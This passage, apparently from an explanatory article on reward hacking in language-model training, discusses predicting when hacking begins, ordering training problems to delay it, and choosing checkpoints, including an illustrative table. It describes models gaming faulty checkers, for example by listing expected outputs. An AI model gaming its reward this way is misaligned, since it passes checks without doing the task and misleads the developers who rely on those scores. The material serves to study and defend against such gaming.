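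A developer could use the whole range of predictions to set a cautious limit. If a fifth of the simulated runs reached onset by step 120 and the simulation was accurate, a real run stopped at that step would have about an 80 percent chance of ending before hacking took over. The prediction still requires earlier runs on the same problems and a detector that recognizes the hacks, so it can't account for a new exploit that the detector misses.

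Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems. The four orders they selected delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary ones. The share of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was higher by only a relative 4.7 percent. For example, a 50 percent share under the ordinary orders would rise to about 52.4 percent. Stopping early may therefore have sacrificed little accuracy in these experiments, although the different problem orders make it hard to isolate the effect of extra training time.

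### The cost of stopping too soon

A model can keep improving on some answers while it exploits the checker on others, so the best stopping point may come after hacking begins. In the invented run below, ordinary answers become more accurate as hacking spreads. The checker accepts every hack, although all of them are wrong.

| Step | Accuracy of ordinary answers | Share of answers that are hacks | True accuracy | Proxy reward |
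|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 150 | 70% | 10% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| 200 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 87.5% |

Stopping at step 100, when the first hacks appear, yields about 4 points less true accuracy than stopping at step 150. Waiting until half of the answers are hacks loses more than 25 points if the developer keeps that checkpoint. Saving frequent checkpoints and returning to one from before the 50 percent threshold avoids most of the loss. The developer can't use proxy reward to find the right checkpoint, because it rises throughout the run. The developer needs trusted scores for new answers from each checkpoint, because the model's answers change during training and earlier scores don't cover the new ones.

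True performance can fall even when the reward is correct, so a fall doesn't show that the checker is faulty. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the correct tests, its validation score peaked at 0.658 after about 60 steps and ended at 0.505. With 10 percent of the groups reversed, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. An early checkpoint was better in both cases, though the peaks are slightly inflated because the same 90 problems were used to select and score it.

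Some runs also recover. When Egashira and colleagues changed the "python" checker to accept the word only 80 percent of the time, Qwen's true reward fell at first and then began to rise after about step 100, though it didn't reach the normal level. Stopping during the fall would have kept a worse model than the final one. At 50 percent, the model didn't exploit the error. In another run, with a different version of the training algorithm and a checker that accepted near misses, true reward stayed level until about step 200 and then declined slightly, so an earlier checkpoint would have been a little better.

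Another drawback of stopping the whole run is that it ends training even on problems with working checkers. A developer could instead go back to a checkpoint from before hacking began, remove or repair the problems with faulty checkers, and resume training. SimHack can help choose which problems to remove or repair by estimating how strongly hacking on one problem spreads to others. The highest-ranked examples in its programming runs included solutions that just listed the expected outputs. These were rarer at first than ordinary wrong solutions, so a developer who inspected only the most common failures could easily have missed them.
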